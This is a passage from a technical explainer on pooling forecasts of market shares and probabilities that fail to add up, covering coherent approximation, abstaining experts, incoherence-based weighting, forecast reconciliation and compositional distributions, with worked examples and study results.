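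Pettigrew prefers the linear pool with squared distance, partly because the geometric pool leads to another disagreement when forecasters also estimate a combination of outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives three outcomes 20%, 30% and 50%, and another gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. They also report 50% and 90% for the first two combined. The linear pool gives the combination 70%, whether the organiser averages the combined figures or adds up the pooled outcomes. The geometric pool of the three separate outcomes gives 74.3%, but the one-step method that uses Kullback-Leibler divergence and counts the combined figure as a fourth answer gives 72.8%.

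### Forecasters who skip a part

A row can be rescaled only if it is complete. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. In practice, experts may prefer to answer only the questions they feel comfortable with.

Suppose Forecaster 3 again gives A, B and C 20%, 25% and 15% but leaves "everyone else" blank, while Forecasters 1 and 2 give complete splits. If the organiser averages each part over whoever answered, A, B and C get 33.3%, 30% and 16.7%, and "everyone else" gets 10%. The total is only 90%, although no forecaster has made a mistake. The averages for A, B and C include all three forecasters, but the average for "everyone else" leaves out Forecaster 3, who expected small buyers to do well.

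Leaving a part blank gives a forecaster a weight of zero for that part only, and the allocation theorem rules out giving a forecaster different weights for different parts. Rescaling the averages makes them add up to 100%, but "everyone else" then gets only 11.1%, compared with 20% if Forecaster 3 had filled in the remaining 40%.

### The coherent approximation principle

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed a method for panels whose members may be incoherent and may answer different questions. Their *coherent approximation principle* selects the coherent forecast with the smallest total squared distance from all the answers that people actually gave. For a split, the calculation has three steps:

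1. For each part $j$, average the answers given, and count them. Call the average $q_j$ and the count $N_j$.
2. Find the excess $E$ of these averages.
3. Remove the excess, changing the parts with fewer answers by more:

$$p_j = q_j - \frac{E / N_j}{\sum_k 1/N_k}.$$

The counts appear because the total squared distance from $N_j$ answers equals $N_j$ times the squared distance from their average, plus a constant. If everyone answers every question, the counts are all equal, and the method is the linear pool followed by additive repair.

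In the example, $E$ is −10. A, B and C have three answers each, so each gains 2.2 points. "Everyone else" has two answers, so it gains 3.3. The resulting shares are 35.6, 32.2, 18.9 and 13.3.

Osherson and Vardi had harder problems in mind, in which people judge logically connected events. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with two events, $p$ and $q$. Alice gives $p$ a 75% chance and $q$ 20%. Bob gives $p$ 60% and $p$ and $q$ together 40%. Chris gives $q$ 0% and the two together 0%. Each forecaster is coherent, but the averages are 67.5% for $p$, 10% for $q$ and 20% for the two together, which is incoherent because $p$ and $q$ can't be more likely to happen together than $q$ is to happen. The nearest coherent forecast raises $q$ to 15% and lowers the chance of the two together to 15%.

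Finding the nearest answer gets difficult as the number of events grows. A direct calculation needs a probability for every combination of outcomes, and 30 yes-or-no events have about a billion combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Predd and colleagues make it manageable by exploiting the fact that people usually judge simple combinations:

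1. Divide the events into small overlapping groups, such as $p$, $q$ and "both $p$ and $q$". No group needs more than three events.
2. Take one group, ignore the rest, and replace its forecasts with the nearest coherent ones.
3. Do the same for the next group, starting from the updated numbers.
4. Go through all the groups again until the numbers stop changing.

No step can raise the total squared error, whichever events happen, because each step is a small repair covered by the guarantee in the previous section. The organiser can therefore stop at any time with a forecast whose total squared error is no higher than the original's.

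However, the final forecast is coherent only within each group. Suppose $p$, $q$ and $r$ each have a probability of 50%, and each pair has no chance of happening together. Every group of three passes the test, but three mutually exclusive events can't have probabilities that add up to 150%. Larger groups would catch more of these errors but take longer to repair. Because the tests here are inequalities, the final numbers may also not be the closest ones that pass. An ordinary split doesn't need this method, since it has only one sum to check.

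### How much the method improved forecasts

Predd and colleagues tested the algorithm on five existing sets of forecasts. Students at Rice University had judged stock prices and economic indicators, basketball fans had judged two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners had judged local house prices and pollution. The panels had 17 to 47 members. Each person judged 34 randomly chosen events, 10 of them simple and 24 of them combinations such as "this and not that".

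The table gives the average person's squared error per forecast (the Brier score), where lower is better. In the last two rows, the panel's forecasts replace each person's.

| | Stocks | Economy | Game 1 | Game 2 | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
| Each person repaired | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Simple average | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
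| Coherent approximation | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

Coherent approximation had the lowest error on all five sets. But the original forecasts of stocks and housing were worse than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25, so there was a lot of error to correct. On four of the sets, simple averaging achieved most of the improvement, and coherent approximation reduced the error left after averaging by only 3% to 7%, compared with 14% on stocks. There were 30 basic events for stocks and 10 for each of the other topics, so averaging combined fewer people's forecasts of each stock event, and the logical links between events probably helped more.

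The results were less favourable to coherent approximation on a second measure, the difference between the average probability given to events that happened and the average given to those that didn't. On this measure, it beat repairing each person's forecasts separately only for stocks.

The algorithm combined the 1,598 stock forecasts in about 10 seconds on a computer from the early 2000s, while Osherson and Vardi's procedure had taken hours.

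### Filling in the gaps

The coherent approximation principle still gives "everyone else" only 13.3% in the running example. Forecaster 3 left that share blank, but their answers for A, B and C add up to 60%, which implies 40% for "everyone else". In *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that the pool should not change when a forecaster writes down a number that their other answers already imply. He calls this *extension invariance* and proves that the coherent approximation principle violates it for every differentiable distance measure.

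The difference seems to arise because forecasters who answer every question supply more numbers and so have more influence, but correcting for this doesn't solve the problem. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) shows this with a similar example. In the running example, dividing each forecaster's total distance by their number of answers raises "everyone else" only from 13.3% to 14.3%.

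| Method | A | B | C | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the answers given | 33.3 | 30 | 16.7 | 10 |
| The same, rescaled | 37.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Coherent approximation | 35.6 | 32.2 | 18.9 | 13.3 |
| Coherent approximation, equal weight per person | 34.6 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 14.3 |
| Gap filled in, then averaged | 33.3 | 30 | 16.7 | 20 |

Pettigrew argues for extension invariance on grounds of accuracy. Suppose one person gives two of three outcomes 10% and 40%, and another gives them 20% and 60%. The implied figures for the third outcome are 50% and 20%, and each person may or may not write theirs down. The coherent approximation gives the third outcome 42.5% if only the first person does, 27.5% if only the second does, and 35% if both or neither do. If the four cases are equally likely, their average result is the linear pool of the completed forecasts. The squared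 error of an average is lower than the average squared error of the numbers in it, so always filling in the missing figures gives a lower expected squared error.

That argument assumes that skipping a question is unrelated to what the forecaster believes, which may be wrong when people skip the parts they know least about. A forecaster may also have forgotten a part. In Pettigrew's example, a person gives rain and sun 50% each for tomorrow and then remembers that it might be misty. Pettigrew answers that extension invariance concerns what a person's stated probabilities commit them to, not what they would say after further thought. This is a good answer if the aim is to summarise what the panel believes, but asking the forecaster is better if the aim is accuracy.

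In favor of coherent approximation, Predd and colleagues note that it gives the most likely true values if each answer is the truth plus an independent random error of the same typical size. Under that assumption, a forecaster who answers four questions supplies more information than one who answers three. But four separate errors would rarely cancel out exactly, so a row that adds up to 100% suggests that the forecaster adjusted the numbers to fit. The fourth number then adds no information to the other three, and filling in the gap is the better method. Coherent approximation makes more sense for forecasters who answered each question separately and whose complete rows don't add up to 100%.

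If a forecaster skips two or more parts, the row can be completed in many ways. Pettigrew recommends the completion that adds the least opinion, which he defines as the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. If someone gives one of three outcomes 80% and skips the other two, each of those gets 10%. If a second person gives 80% to a different outcome and skips the rest, the linear pool of the two completed rows is 45%, 45% and 10%. Choosing the split closest to all the rows the two people could have meant gives 50%, 50% and 0%. Pettigrew objects to this because neither person's answer requires the zero.

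He designed this rule for stating the view of a group, as in a textbook or a court case, where an author shouldn't attribute to colleagues views they haven't expressed. An even division is weaker for forecasting because it depends on how many parts the organiser lists. It may be better to divide the remainder in the other forecasters' proportions. If a fourth panel member gives A 50% and skips the rest, the proportions from the pool of Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 give 22.5%, 12.5% and 15% for B, C and "everyone else", while an even division gives 16.7% to each. With the pool's proportions, the fourth member changes the forecast for A but not how the remainder is divided.

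### Incoherence as a sign of unreliability

An organiser with no record of past accuracy might use incoherence to judge forecasters. The more someone's numbers have to change to become coherent, the less weight they get. Two papers developed this idea:

- *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, published in 2011, used nearly half a million probability estimates by about 16,000 people of events related to the 2008 US presidential election. It combined coherent approximation with weights based on two measures of each person's credibility. The weighted version was significantly more accurate than the unweighted one and took about as long to run.
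- *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, published in 2013, asked people extra related questions and used the answers both to repair and to weight their forecasts. In two studies, the result was up to 30% better than an equally weighted average.

In the 2013 studies, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. For example, the statements on one topic were that the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that it wasn't Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. The related statements were far apart in one experiment and came one after another in the other.

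Collins, Mandel and colleagues later reanalysed these data in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. They repaired every forecast before pooling, so any further improvement came from the weights alone. They then drew simulated groups of up to 100 people and compared several ways of turning incoherence into weights. One, from the 2011 paper, gives each person the weight $e^{-\beta \iota}$, where $\iota$ is the distance between the original and repaired forecasts and $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

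Weighting reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. It worked better when people saw the related statements far apart. In groups of two, it beat equal weights in more than 82% of simulations when the statements were apart and in more than 59% when they were together. Collins and colleagues explain that people who see related statements together can make their numbers consistent without knowing the answer, whereas those who stay consistent when the statements are apart mostly do know it.

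The weights helped much less when they were based on a person's consistency on other topics. The improvement was small when the statements were far apart and almost vanished when they were together. Incoherence on a question was therefore a useful sign of ignorance about that question, but a poor guide to general forecasting skill.

Collins and colleagues also used data from four experiments in which 2,858 people calculated probabilities about imaginary turtles from statistics they had just read. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38%. This is weak evidence that weighting improves forecasts, because the right answers followed from the rules of probability, so anyone who applied the rules correctly was both coherent and accurate.

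In the turtle experiments, four participants answered 50% to every question, which was perfectly coherent but off by about 25 points on average. When the weights penalized incoherence most heavily, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 in some conditions, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these people, who then had a great deal of influence. The extra questions in the 2013 paper partly remedy this by making such answers incoherent. Someone who answers 50% for Armstrong and 50% for "not Armstrong" is coherent, but not if they also answer 50% for Aldrin and 50% for "one of the two".

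Earlier studies by Wright and colleagues, between 1987 and 1994, found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues reply that those studies were too small to detect one and measured incoherence in a way that let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Other studies have since found a link. In one, the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament were also more coherent than the rest.

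All of these experiments used probabilities of events, and the idea may work less well for market shares. Forecaster 4's row is 0.1 from the nearest split, so with $\beta = 10$ the exponential formula would give Forecaster 4 about 37% of each other forecaster's weight, which lowers the pooled share for company A from 35% to 34.1%. A forecaster who gives every buyer 25% still gets full weight, and so does one who counts obsolete chips but makes the numbers add up. An extra question about two buyers' combined share would catch some people who give the same answer to everything.

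Coherence is also informative only if forecasters can't see the sum of their answers, but showing them the sum helps them find their mistakes. An organiser can get both benefits by asking about the parts separately, recording the excess, and then showing each forecaster the total and asking for a correction. The original answers would determine the weights, and the corrected answers would go into the pool. The evidence supports weights for the question at hand, not for the person, so the organiser should calculate new weights for each split.

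## Weighting forecasts by the size and correlation of their errors

An organiser with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can measure how large the errors on each part have been. When the forecasts add up to more than the total, the organiser can then take most of the excess from the parts with the largest errors. The statistical forecasting literature calls this kind of adjustment *reconciliation*.

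### Taking the excess from the least certain parts

Suppose Forecaster 4's past errors average zero on every part and have standard deviations of 6 points for company A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for "everyone else". Suppose also that the four errors are independent. A change of 5 points is then a modest correction to A but an implausibly large one to "everyone else". Dividing each squared change by the variance of that part's error, $\sigma_i^2$, puts them on the same scale. The repaired shares $g_i$ are the ones that minimise

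$$\sum_i \frac{(g_i - f_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i = 100.$$

At the minimum, each part's change is the same multiple of its variance, so

$$g_i = f_i - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}\, E.$$

The variances are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. Company A therefore absorbs 36/50 of the 20-point excess, or 14.4 points. B loses 3.6 points, C loses 1.6 and "everyone else" loses 0.4.

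The result for A is a weighted average of two estimates. Forecaster 4 gives A 45%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The other three forecasts add up to 75%, which implies 25% for A, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. Weighting the two estimates by the inverse of their variances gives 30.6%.

The last column of the table is the average total squared error over many forecasts with these error sizes, if every repair divides the excess in the proportions shown.

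| Repair | A | B | C | Everyone else | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| Additive | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 37.5 |
| Proportional | 37.5 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 12.5 | 30.1 |
| Variance-weighted | 30.6 | 31.4 | 23.4 | 14.6 | 22.1 |

Only the variance-weighted repair puts A behind B. Additive and proportional repair are special cases of the variance-weighted formula. Additive repair is right if every part's error has the same variance, and proportional repair is right if the variance is proportional to the forecast. In this example, proportional repair treats A's error variance as three times that of "everyone else", but it is 36 times as large.

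Forecasters can also set the weights by judgement. When Wang and colleagues repaired retail forecasts, they gave weekly forecasts of single products a weight of 1, daily forecasts of product groups 1,000 and monthly forecasts of product families 50,000, before adjusting for scale. They suggest tuning such weights by repairing old forecasts and comparing the results with what happened.

### Correlated errors and the general formula

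Errors on different parts are often correlated. For example, a forecaster who credits some of B's chips to A will be too high on A and too low on B, and the two errors will cancel in the sum. When the forecasts add up to more than the fixed total, each part is therefore adjusted for the excess in proportion to the covariance between its error and the excess.

Suppose the errors on A and B have a correlation of −0.5, so their covariance is −9. The covariance with the excess is then 36 − 9 = 27 for A, 9 − 9 = 0 for B, 4 for C and 1 for "everyone else", for a total of 32. The repaired shares are 28.1, 35, 22.5 and 14.4. B stays at 35 because its error is no longer correlated with the excess. With a stronger negative correlation, the repair would raise B's share even though the forecasts add up to too much.

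The general formula covers any number of linear constraints. Let $f$ be the list of forecasts and $W$ the covariance matrix of their errors, which holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. Each row of the matrix $C$ describes one sum, and the list $c$ holds the required totals. The repaired forecast is

$$\tilde f = f - W C^\top (C W C^\top)^{-1} (C f - c).$$

For a split, $C$ is a single row of ones, $c$ is 100 and $Cf - c$ is the excess. $WC^\top$ contains the covariances between the errors and the excess, and $CWC^\top$ is the variance of the excess. This operation is a projection because it moves any forecast onto the set of coherent ones and leaves coherent forecasts unchanged.

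*Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) shows that this method is equivalent to a regression. The analyst regresses past errors on past excesses, predicts the current errors from the current excess, and subtracts the prediction. The method can therefore correct a forecast only if its shares don't add up to the fixed total. If Forecaster 3 always gives "everyone else" 15 points too many but makes the row add up to 100, reconciliation will never change the forecast, however long the record.

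Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman published the standard version, called *minimum trace*, in 2019. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, which here is the sum of the error variances after the repair. Using the true $W$ makes that sum as small as possible among linear repairs that leave coherent forecasts unchanged. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) notes that such repairs add no bias of their own. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) calls minimum trace the current state of the art for point forecasts. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) proves that minimum trace also gives the best expected logarithmic score of any projection if the errors have a joint normal distribution.

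As an earlier section explained, a repair weighted by past errors can increase the squared error in a particular case, but on average minimum trace doesn't make the forecast for any part worse, provided the forecasts are unbiased and $W$ is correct.

### When the total is also a forecast

Most work on reconciliation concerns totals that are themselves uncertain. For example, the analysts in the first section forecast company budgets that add up to $120 billion, while a fifth analyst predicts a total of $100 billion. If the standard deviations are $6, $3, $2 and $1 billion for the companies and $5 billion for the total, the five variances add up to 75, of which the fifth analyst's is 25. The total therefore rises by a third of the gap, to $106.7 billion, and company A's budget falls by only $9.6 billion, to $35.4 billion.

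Sometimes one forecast should stay fixed while the others are adjusted to add up. In *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022) point out that reconciliation can worsen the forecast for a single series, and that several case studies found this for the overall total, which managers often care about most. Their method keeps chosen forecasts fixed and adjusts the rest, and they prove that it adds no bias. At least one number in each sum must be adjustable. A split into shares is the simplest case, because the total is fixed at 100 and all the shares can change.

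### Several experts in one calculation

Forecasters can also be better at different parts. The allocation theorem rules out giving a forecaster a different weight for each part, but it assumes that the pooled share for a part depends only on the forecasts for that part. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo drop that assumption and combine and reconcile all the forecasts together, a method they call *optimal coherent combination*.

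Their method lists every forecast from every expert in one long list $\hat y$. The list $y$ contains the unknown true values, one for each part. The matrix $K$ contains zeros and ones that match each forecast to the part it describes, and an expert who skips a part simply has no entry for it. $W$ now holds the covariances between all the errors, across parts and across experts. The method chooses

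$$\tilde y = \arg\min_y\, (\hat y - K y)^\top W^{-1} (\hat y - K y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C y = c.$$

(Girolimetto and Di Fonzo write the constraints with zero on the right-hand side, which is the same thing after a shift.) The solution has a closed form:

$$W_c = (K^\top W^{-1} K)^{-1}, \qquad \hat y_c = W_c K^\top W^{-1} \hat y,$$

$$\tilde y = \hat y_c - W_c C^\top (C W_c C^\top)^{-1} (C \hat y_c - c).$$

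Here $\hat y_c$ is the most accurate unbiased linear combination that ignores the constraint, and $W_c$ is the covariance matrix of its errors. The last line applies the reconciliation formula to $\hat y_c$, using $W_c$ in place of $W$.

In an example with two forecasters, Forecaster 5 gives shares of 40, 30, 20 and 16, which add up to 106, with standard deviations of 3, 3, 2 and 2. Forecaster 4 has the same record as before, and all the errors are independent. The formula puts 80% of the weight on Forecaster 5 for company A and 80% on Forecaster 4 for "everyone else", and it weights the two equally for B and C. The combined shares are 41, 32.5, 22.5 and 15.2, which exceed the total by 11.2. The final step subtracts this excess from the shares in proportion to their combined variances.

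| Method | A | B | C | Everyone else | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average equally, then reconcile | 34.8 | 29.4 | 21.1 | 14.6 | 11.0 |
| Reconcile each, then average equally | 34.3 | 29.7 | 21.2 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| Optimal coherent combination | 35.4 | 29.0 | 21.0 | 14.6 | 9.2 |

The gain over the two-step methods is modest, even though the two forecasters have quite different strengths. The three methods give identical results if errors are uncorrelated between experts and every expert's errors have the same covariance matrix.

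The formula also gives both of the last section's answers for a forecaster who leaves "everyone else" blank. If the errors are independent and equally large, it reduces to the coherent approximation principle and gives 13.3%. If the errors in each row always sum to zero, it gives 20%, the same as filling in the gap. In that case $W$ has no inverse, so the organiser should drop one part from every row, combine the others, and find the missing share by subtraction.

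### What the optimality result assumes

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo prove that their forecast has the smallest error variance of any linear, unbiased and coherent combination. This holds for each part and for any weighted sum of parts, such as the combined share of A and B. They write the error of any other such combination as the optimal error plus an extra term. Because both combinations are unbiased, the extra term is uncorrelated with the optimal error, so it can only add variance. They also prove that their forecast's error variance is never larger than that of any single expert's forecast for the same quantity.

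The result depends on two assumptions: every expert is unbiased, and the organiser knows $W$. In practice, $W$ has to come from past errors. The usual estimate averages the products of those errors, and analysts often *shrink* it towards a matrix without correlations:

$$\hat W_{\text{shr}} = \lambda\, \mathrm{diag}(\hat W) + (1 - \lambda)\, \hat W.$$

Shrinking leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every correlation by $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo recommend going further by assuming that different experts' errors are uncorrelated, so their default version estimates correlations only between one expert's errors on different parts.

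### The simulation

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo first tested this default version on simulated data with seven series: a total, two subtotals and the four series that make them up. Panels had 4, 10 or 20 experts, and the method estimated the covariances from 50, 100 or 200 past rounds. Combining these options with six settings for the experts' skill, noise and bias gave 54 cases. Each case had 500 replications with 100 test rounds.

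By their count, the method ranked first in 51 of 54 cases when every expert forecast everything, and in 50 of 54 when some experts skipped rounds. The table shows results for the simplest setting, with complete panels and 100 past rounds. Each figure is the mean absolute error divided by that of a plain average of the experts' forecasts, so lower is better.

| Experts | Average, then reconcile | Reconcile, then average | Default version | All correlations estimated |
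|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.946 | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0.939 |
| 10 | 0.979 | 0.959 | 0.947 | 1.109 |
| 20 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.972 | 1.286 |

With four experts, the default version reduced the error by about 11%, and reconciling each expert's forecasts before averaging was enough to achieve most of that reduction. With 20 experts, the reduction was under 3%, because a plain average of many experts' forecasts already cancels most of their individual noise.

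The last column shows that estimating too many parameters increases the error. Twenty experts forecasting seven series give 140 forecasts per round, whose covariance matrix has 9,870 distinct entries. Estimating all of them from 100 rounds, even with shrinkage, produced errors 29% larger than those of a plain average. The default version estimates only 560 entries.

When the noise on different series was uncorrelated and every expert forecast every series, a simpler version that used only variances matched or narrowly beat the default in four of the six settings. The default did worst relative to the other methods when experts differed greatly in how well they read the underlying signals. With 20 such experts and 200 past rounds, weighting the experts separately for each series and then reconciling gave a ratio of 0.913, compared with 0.950 for the default.

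Skipped rounds did more harm to weights based on past accuracy. In the simplest setting with 20 experts, weighting each series by past variances and then reconciling gave errors nearly 40% larger than those of the plain average. Equal weights followed by reconciliation performed almost as well as the default version (0.969 against 0.968). Reconciling each expert's forecasts before combining them isn't possible when experts forecast different sets of series.

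### Electricity generation in Australia

The second test used daily electricity generation in Australia, divided by source into 23 series, 15 of them at the most detailed level. The "experts" were three standard statistical models. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo started with 140 days of data and forecast one to seven days ahead, then added one day of data at a time and forecast again. This produced 220 to 226 forecasts for each horizon. The figures are again ratios to the plain average of the three models.

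| Method | Absolute error, 1 day | Absolute error, 1–7 days | Squared error, 1 day | Squared error, 1–7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1.045 | 1.033 | 1.080 | 1.039 |
| Best single model, reconciled | 1.032 | 1.024 | 1.048 | 1.026 |
| Average equally, then reconcile | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Weight by variance, then reconcile | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.959 | 0.991 |
| Reconcile, then average equally | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.986 |
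| Optimal coherent combination | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.948 | 0.981 |

Optimal coherent combination had the lowest absolute error at every horizon, but over the whole week it was only 1.6% better than the plain average and 0.4% better than the best two-step method. Reconciling and then averaging had lower squared error five to seven days ahead. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also tested which methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. For absolute error over the whole week, at the strictest of three settings, optimal coherent combination was in this group for 20 of the 23 series, and two of the two-step methods were each in it for 20 as well.

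Averaging the models mattered more than reconciling them. Even after reconciliation, the best single model was worse than the plain average. Also estimating the correlations between models again did worse than the plain average, with an absolute error 2.7% higher.

An organiser with a few forecasters would therefore lose little by reconciling each row and averaging the results. The joint method is most useful when forecasters skip parts.

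### Too few outcomes

The electricity models were fitted to at least 140 days of errors, while a forecaster of annual market shares gets only one new error per share each year.

A short record is often enough to estimate variances, even though an estimate from ten normally distributed errors is typically about 45% too high or too low. If the organiser takes A's variance to be 20 instead of 36, the average squared error of Forecaster 4's repaired row rises only from 22.1 to 23.4. If the organiser takes it to be 9, the error rises to 30.2, which is no better than proportional repair, a method that needs no record.

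Correlations are harder to estimate. With ten outcomes, the estimated correlation between two unrelated errors is typically about 0.3 away from zero. A panel of five forecasters and four parts has 190 correlations, so some of the estimates will be large by chance. The matrix of estimated correlations also has no inverse when there are more forecasts than outcomes. Even with more data, the full matrix can become ill-conditioned when errors are strongly correlated (*Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation for Urban Rail Transit Demand Prediction under Operational Disruptions*, 2026). Tiny changes in the data then produce large changes in the weights.

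Using variances alone avoids most of this. *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026), a paper on reconciliation software, says such solutions are typically fast and stable. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* (2025) instead minimises the worst-case error over a range of plausible covariance matrices. It also notes that the pattern of errors may change, which is likely in a market where a new company can become a major buyer within a year or two.

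The default version assumes that experts' errors are uncorrelated, so if nine of ten forecasters rely on the same analyst, it counts them as nine independent opinions. This is a problem for ensembles of language models, whose errors tend to be correlated.

### Biased forecasters

The formulas assume that past errors average zero, but people who consider each part separately may overestimate all of them. Suppose Forecaster 4 is usually 5 points too high on every part. Subtracting 5 from each number gives 40, 30, 20 and 10, which already add up to 100. The variance-weighted repair instead takes 14.4 points from A and 0.4 from "everyone else", leaving A about 9 points too low and "everyone else" about 5 too high.

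A large excess can be a sign of this. With the standard deviations above and independent errors, the excess has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so an excess of 20 or more should occur only about once in 430 forecasts. If one does occur, either the record doesn't describe this forecaster well or something specific has gone wrong.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo leave it to the user to remove bias. Their method still did well in the simulation where each expert had a random bias, with a ratio of 0.891 for four experts and 100 past rounds. But those biases were independent and averaged zero across experts, so they partly cancelled out. A bias shared by the whole panel, such as a habit of overrating well-known companies, would remain after pooling and reconciliation.

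### Small shares below zero

A linear formula can push a share below zero. Suppose Forecaster 4's past errors instead had standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 points for A, B and C and 6 for "everyone else". The repair would then take 14.4 points from "everyone else", leaving it with 0.6%. If Forecaster 4 had also given A one more point, that share would be negative.

In experiments on real data in *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021), reconciliation with equal weights gave negative forecasts for between 15 and 119 series in every replication. Requiring non-negative forecasts slightly improved overall accuracy, mainly for the many small series with irregular sales. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) cites an earlier finding that replacing negative values with zero gives forecasts of similar quality to exact optimisation, with much less computation.

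If the errors are independent, the organiser can restore the total by setting any negative share to zero, removing the remaining excess from the other shares in proportion to their error variances, and repeating until no share is negative.

The zero is usually a poor forecast. A share can't be negative, so its mean is zero only if the share is certain to be zero, and a standard deviation of 6 points means the forecaster is far from certain. The problem arises because the formula uses the same error size for a part whatever its share, although a forecast of 2% can't be 6 points too high.

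## Pooling full probability distributions over splits

A probability distribution that covers only coherent splits never produces a negative share, whereas the reconciliation formulas in the last section can. It also lets forecasters show how uncertain they are and which parts they expect to move together. To pool such forecasts, the organiser needs a way to describe each forecaster's distribution and a rule for combining the distributions.

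### The Dirichlet distribution and its limits

The first section described the Dirichlet distribution by its mean split and its concentration, $\phi$. The usual formula has one parameter for each part, $\alpha_i = \phi\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the part's mean share. With shares written as fractions, the probability density of a split $x$ is

$$f(x) = \frac{\Gamma(\phi)}{\prod_i \Gamma(\alpha_i)} \prod_i x_i^{\alpha_i - 1}.$$

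The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The first factor only makes the total probability equal 1. If Forecaster 1's row is the mean and the concentration is 20, the parameters are 10, 5, 3 and 2. Company A's share then has a 90% chance of being between about 32% and 68%.

To simulate a split, one draws an independent random amount for each part from a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha_i$, then divides each amount by their sum. The parts therefore affect one another only through the division. As *Compositional random forest* (2026) explains, the mean split and the concentration determine every covariance:

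$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = -\frac{\mu_i \mu_j}{\phi + 1}.$$

The correlations between shares in a Dirichlet distribution are all negative and don't depend on the concentration. For companies B and C in Forecaster 1's row, the correlation is −0.24. A Dirichlet distribution therefore can't express a forecaster's belief that B and C will rise and fall together because they buy from the same supplier. It also has a single concentration for all the parts, so it can't express the beliefs of a forecaster who is sure of the share of "everyone else" but has no idea how A and B will divide the rest.

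### Modelling the ratios between shares

The main alternative is the *logistic-normal distribution*. The analyst chooses one part as a reference and takes the logarithm of each other part's ratio to it, $y_i = \ln(x_i/x_{\text{ref}})$. As *A flexible Bayesian tool for CoDa mixed models* (2023) defines it, a split has a logistic-normal distribution if these log-ratios have a joint normal distribution. The analyst can turn any set of log-ratios back into shares with

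$$x_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{1 + \sum_k e^{y_k}}, \qquad x_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_k e^{y_k}}.$$

The shares are always positive and add up to 1, and the correlations between log-ratios can be positive or negative. Suppose B and C depend on the same supplier, and a good year for that supplier multiplies both companies' ratios to the other buyers by 1.5. Starting from Forecaster 1's row, B rises to 31.3% and C to 18.8%. A bad year that divides the ratios by 1.5 lowers B to 19.2% and C to 11.5%.

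This flexibility requires more parameters. *A method for Bayesian regression modelling of composition data* (2018) notes that the Dirichlet has only one parameter per part. The logistic-normal has nine for four parts and 54 for ten. Like any method based on log-ratios, the logistic-normal also fails when a share is exactly zero.

The centre of a logistic-normal distribution, converted back to shares, differs from the distribution's mean split. With two parts, suppose the log-ratio of the smaller to the larger is centred on log(1/9) with a standard deviation of 1. Converting the centre back gives the smaller part 10%, but its mean share is about 13%. An analyst who publishes the converted centre as the mean will understate small shares, so it is safer to average the simulated splits.

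### Trends and sudden breaks

Recent models for shares that change over time combine the two approaches. The log-ratios of the mean split follow trends, seasons and recent values, and the actual split has a Dirichlet distribution around that mean. Katz and Maierhofer (2025) used this design in *Forecasting the U.S. Renewable-Energy Mix* for the monthly shares of seven renewable energy sources in the United States, and let the concentration vary with the time of year.

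They made forecasts for the next twelve months from 61 starting points between 2019 and 2024. One month ahead, their model's average error, measured on whole distributions, was about a quarter lower than that of a normal model of the log-ratios. Its advantage grew at longer horizons, mostly because its distributions had a more suitable width. Its point forecasts were about as accurate as the normal model's for the first eight months and slightly worse after that. The model also beat two simple rules that repeat past shares, but this is a weaker test because the rules' forecasts had no spread.

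Sudden changes are harder to forecast. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, adds a shift to the log-ratios of the mean split:

$$\text{shift at time } t = \Delta \cdot w_t \cdot v.$$

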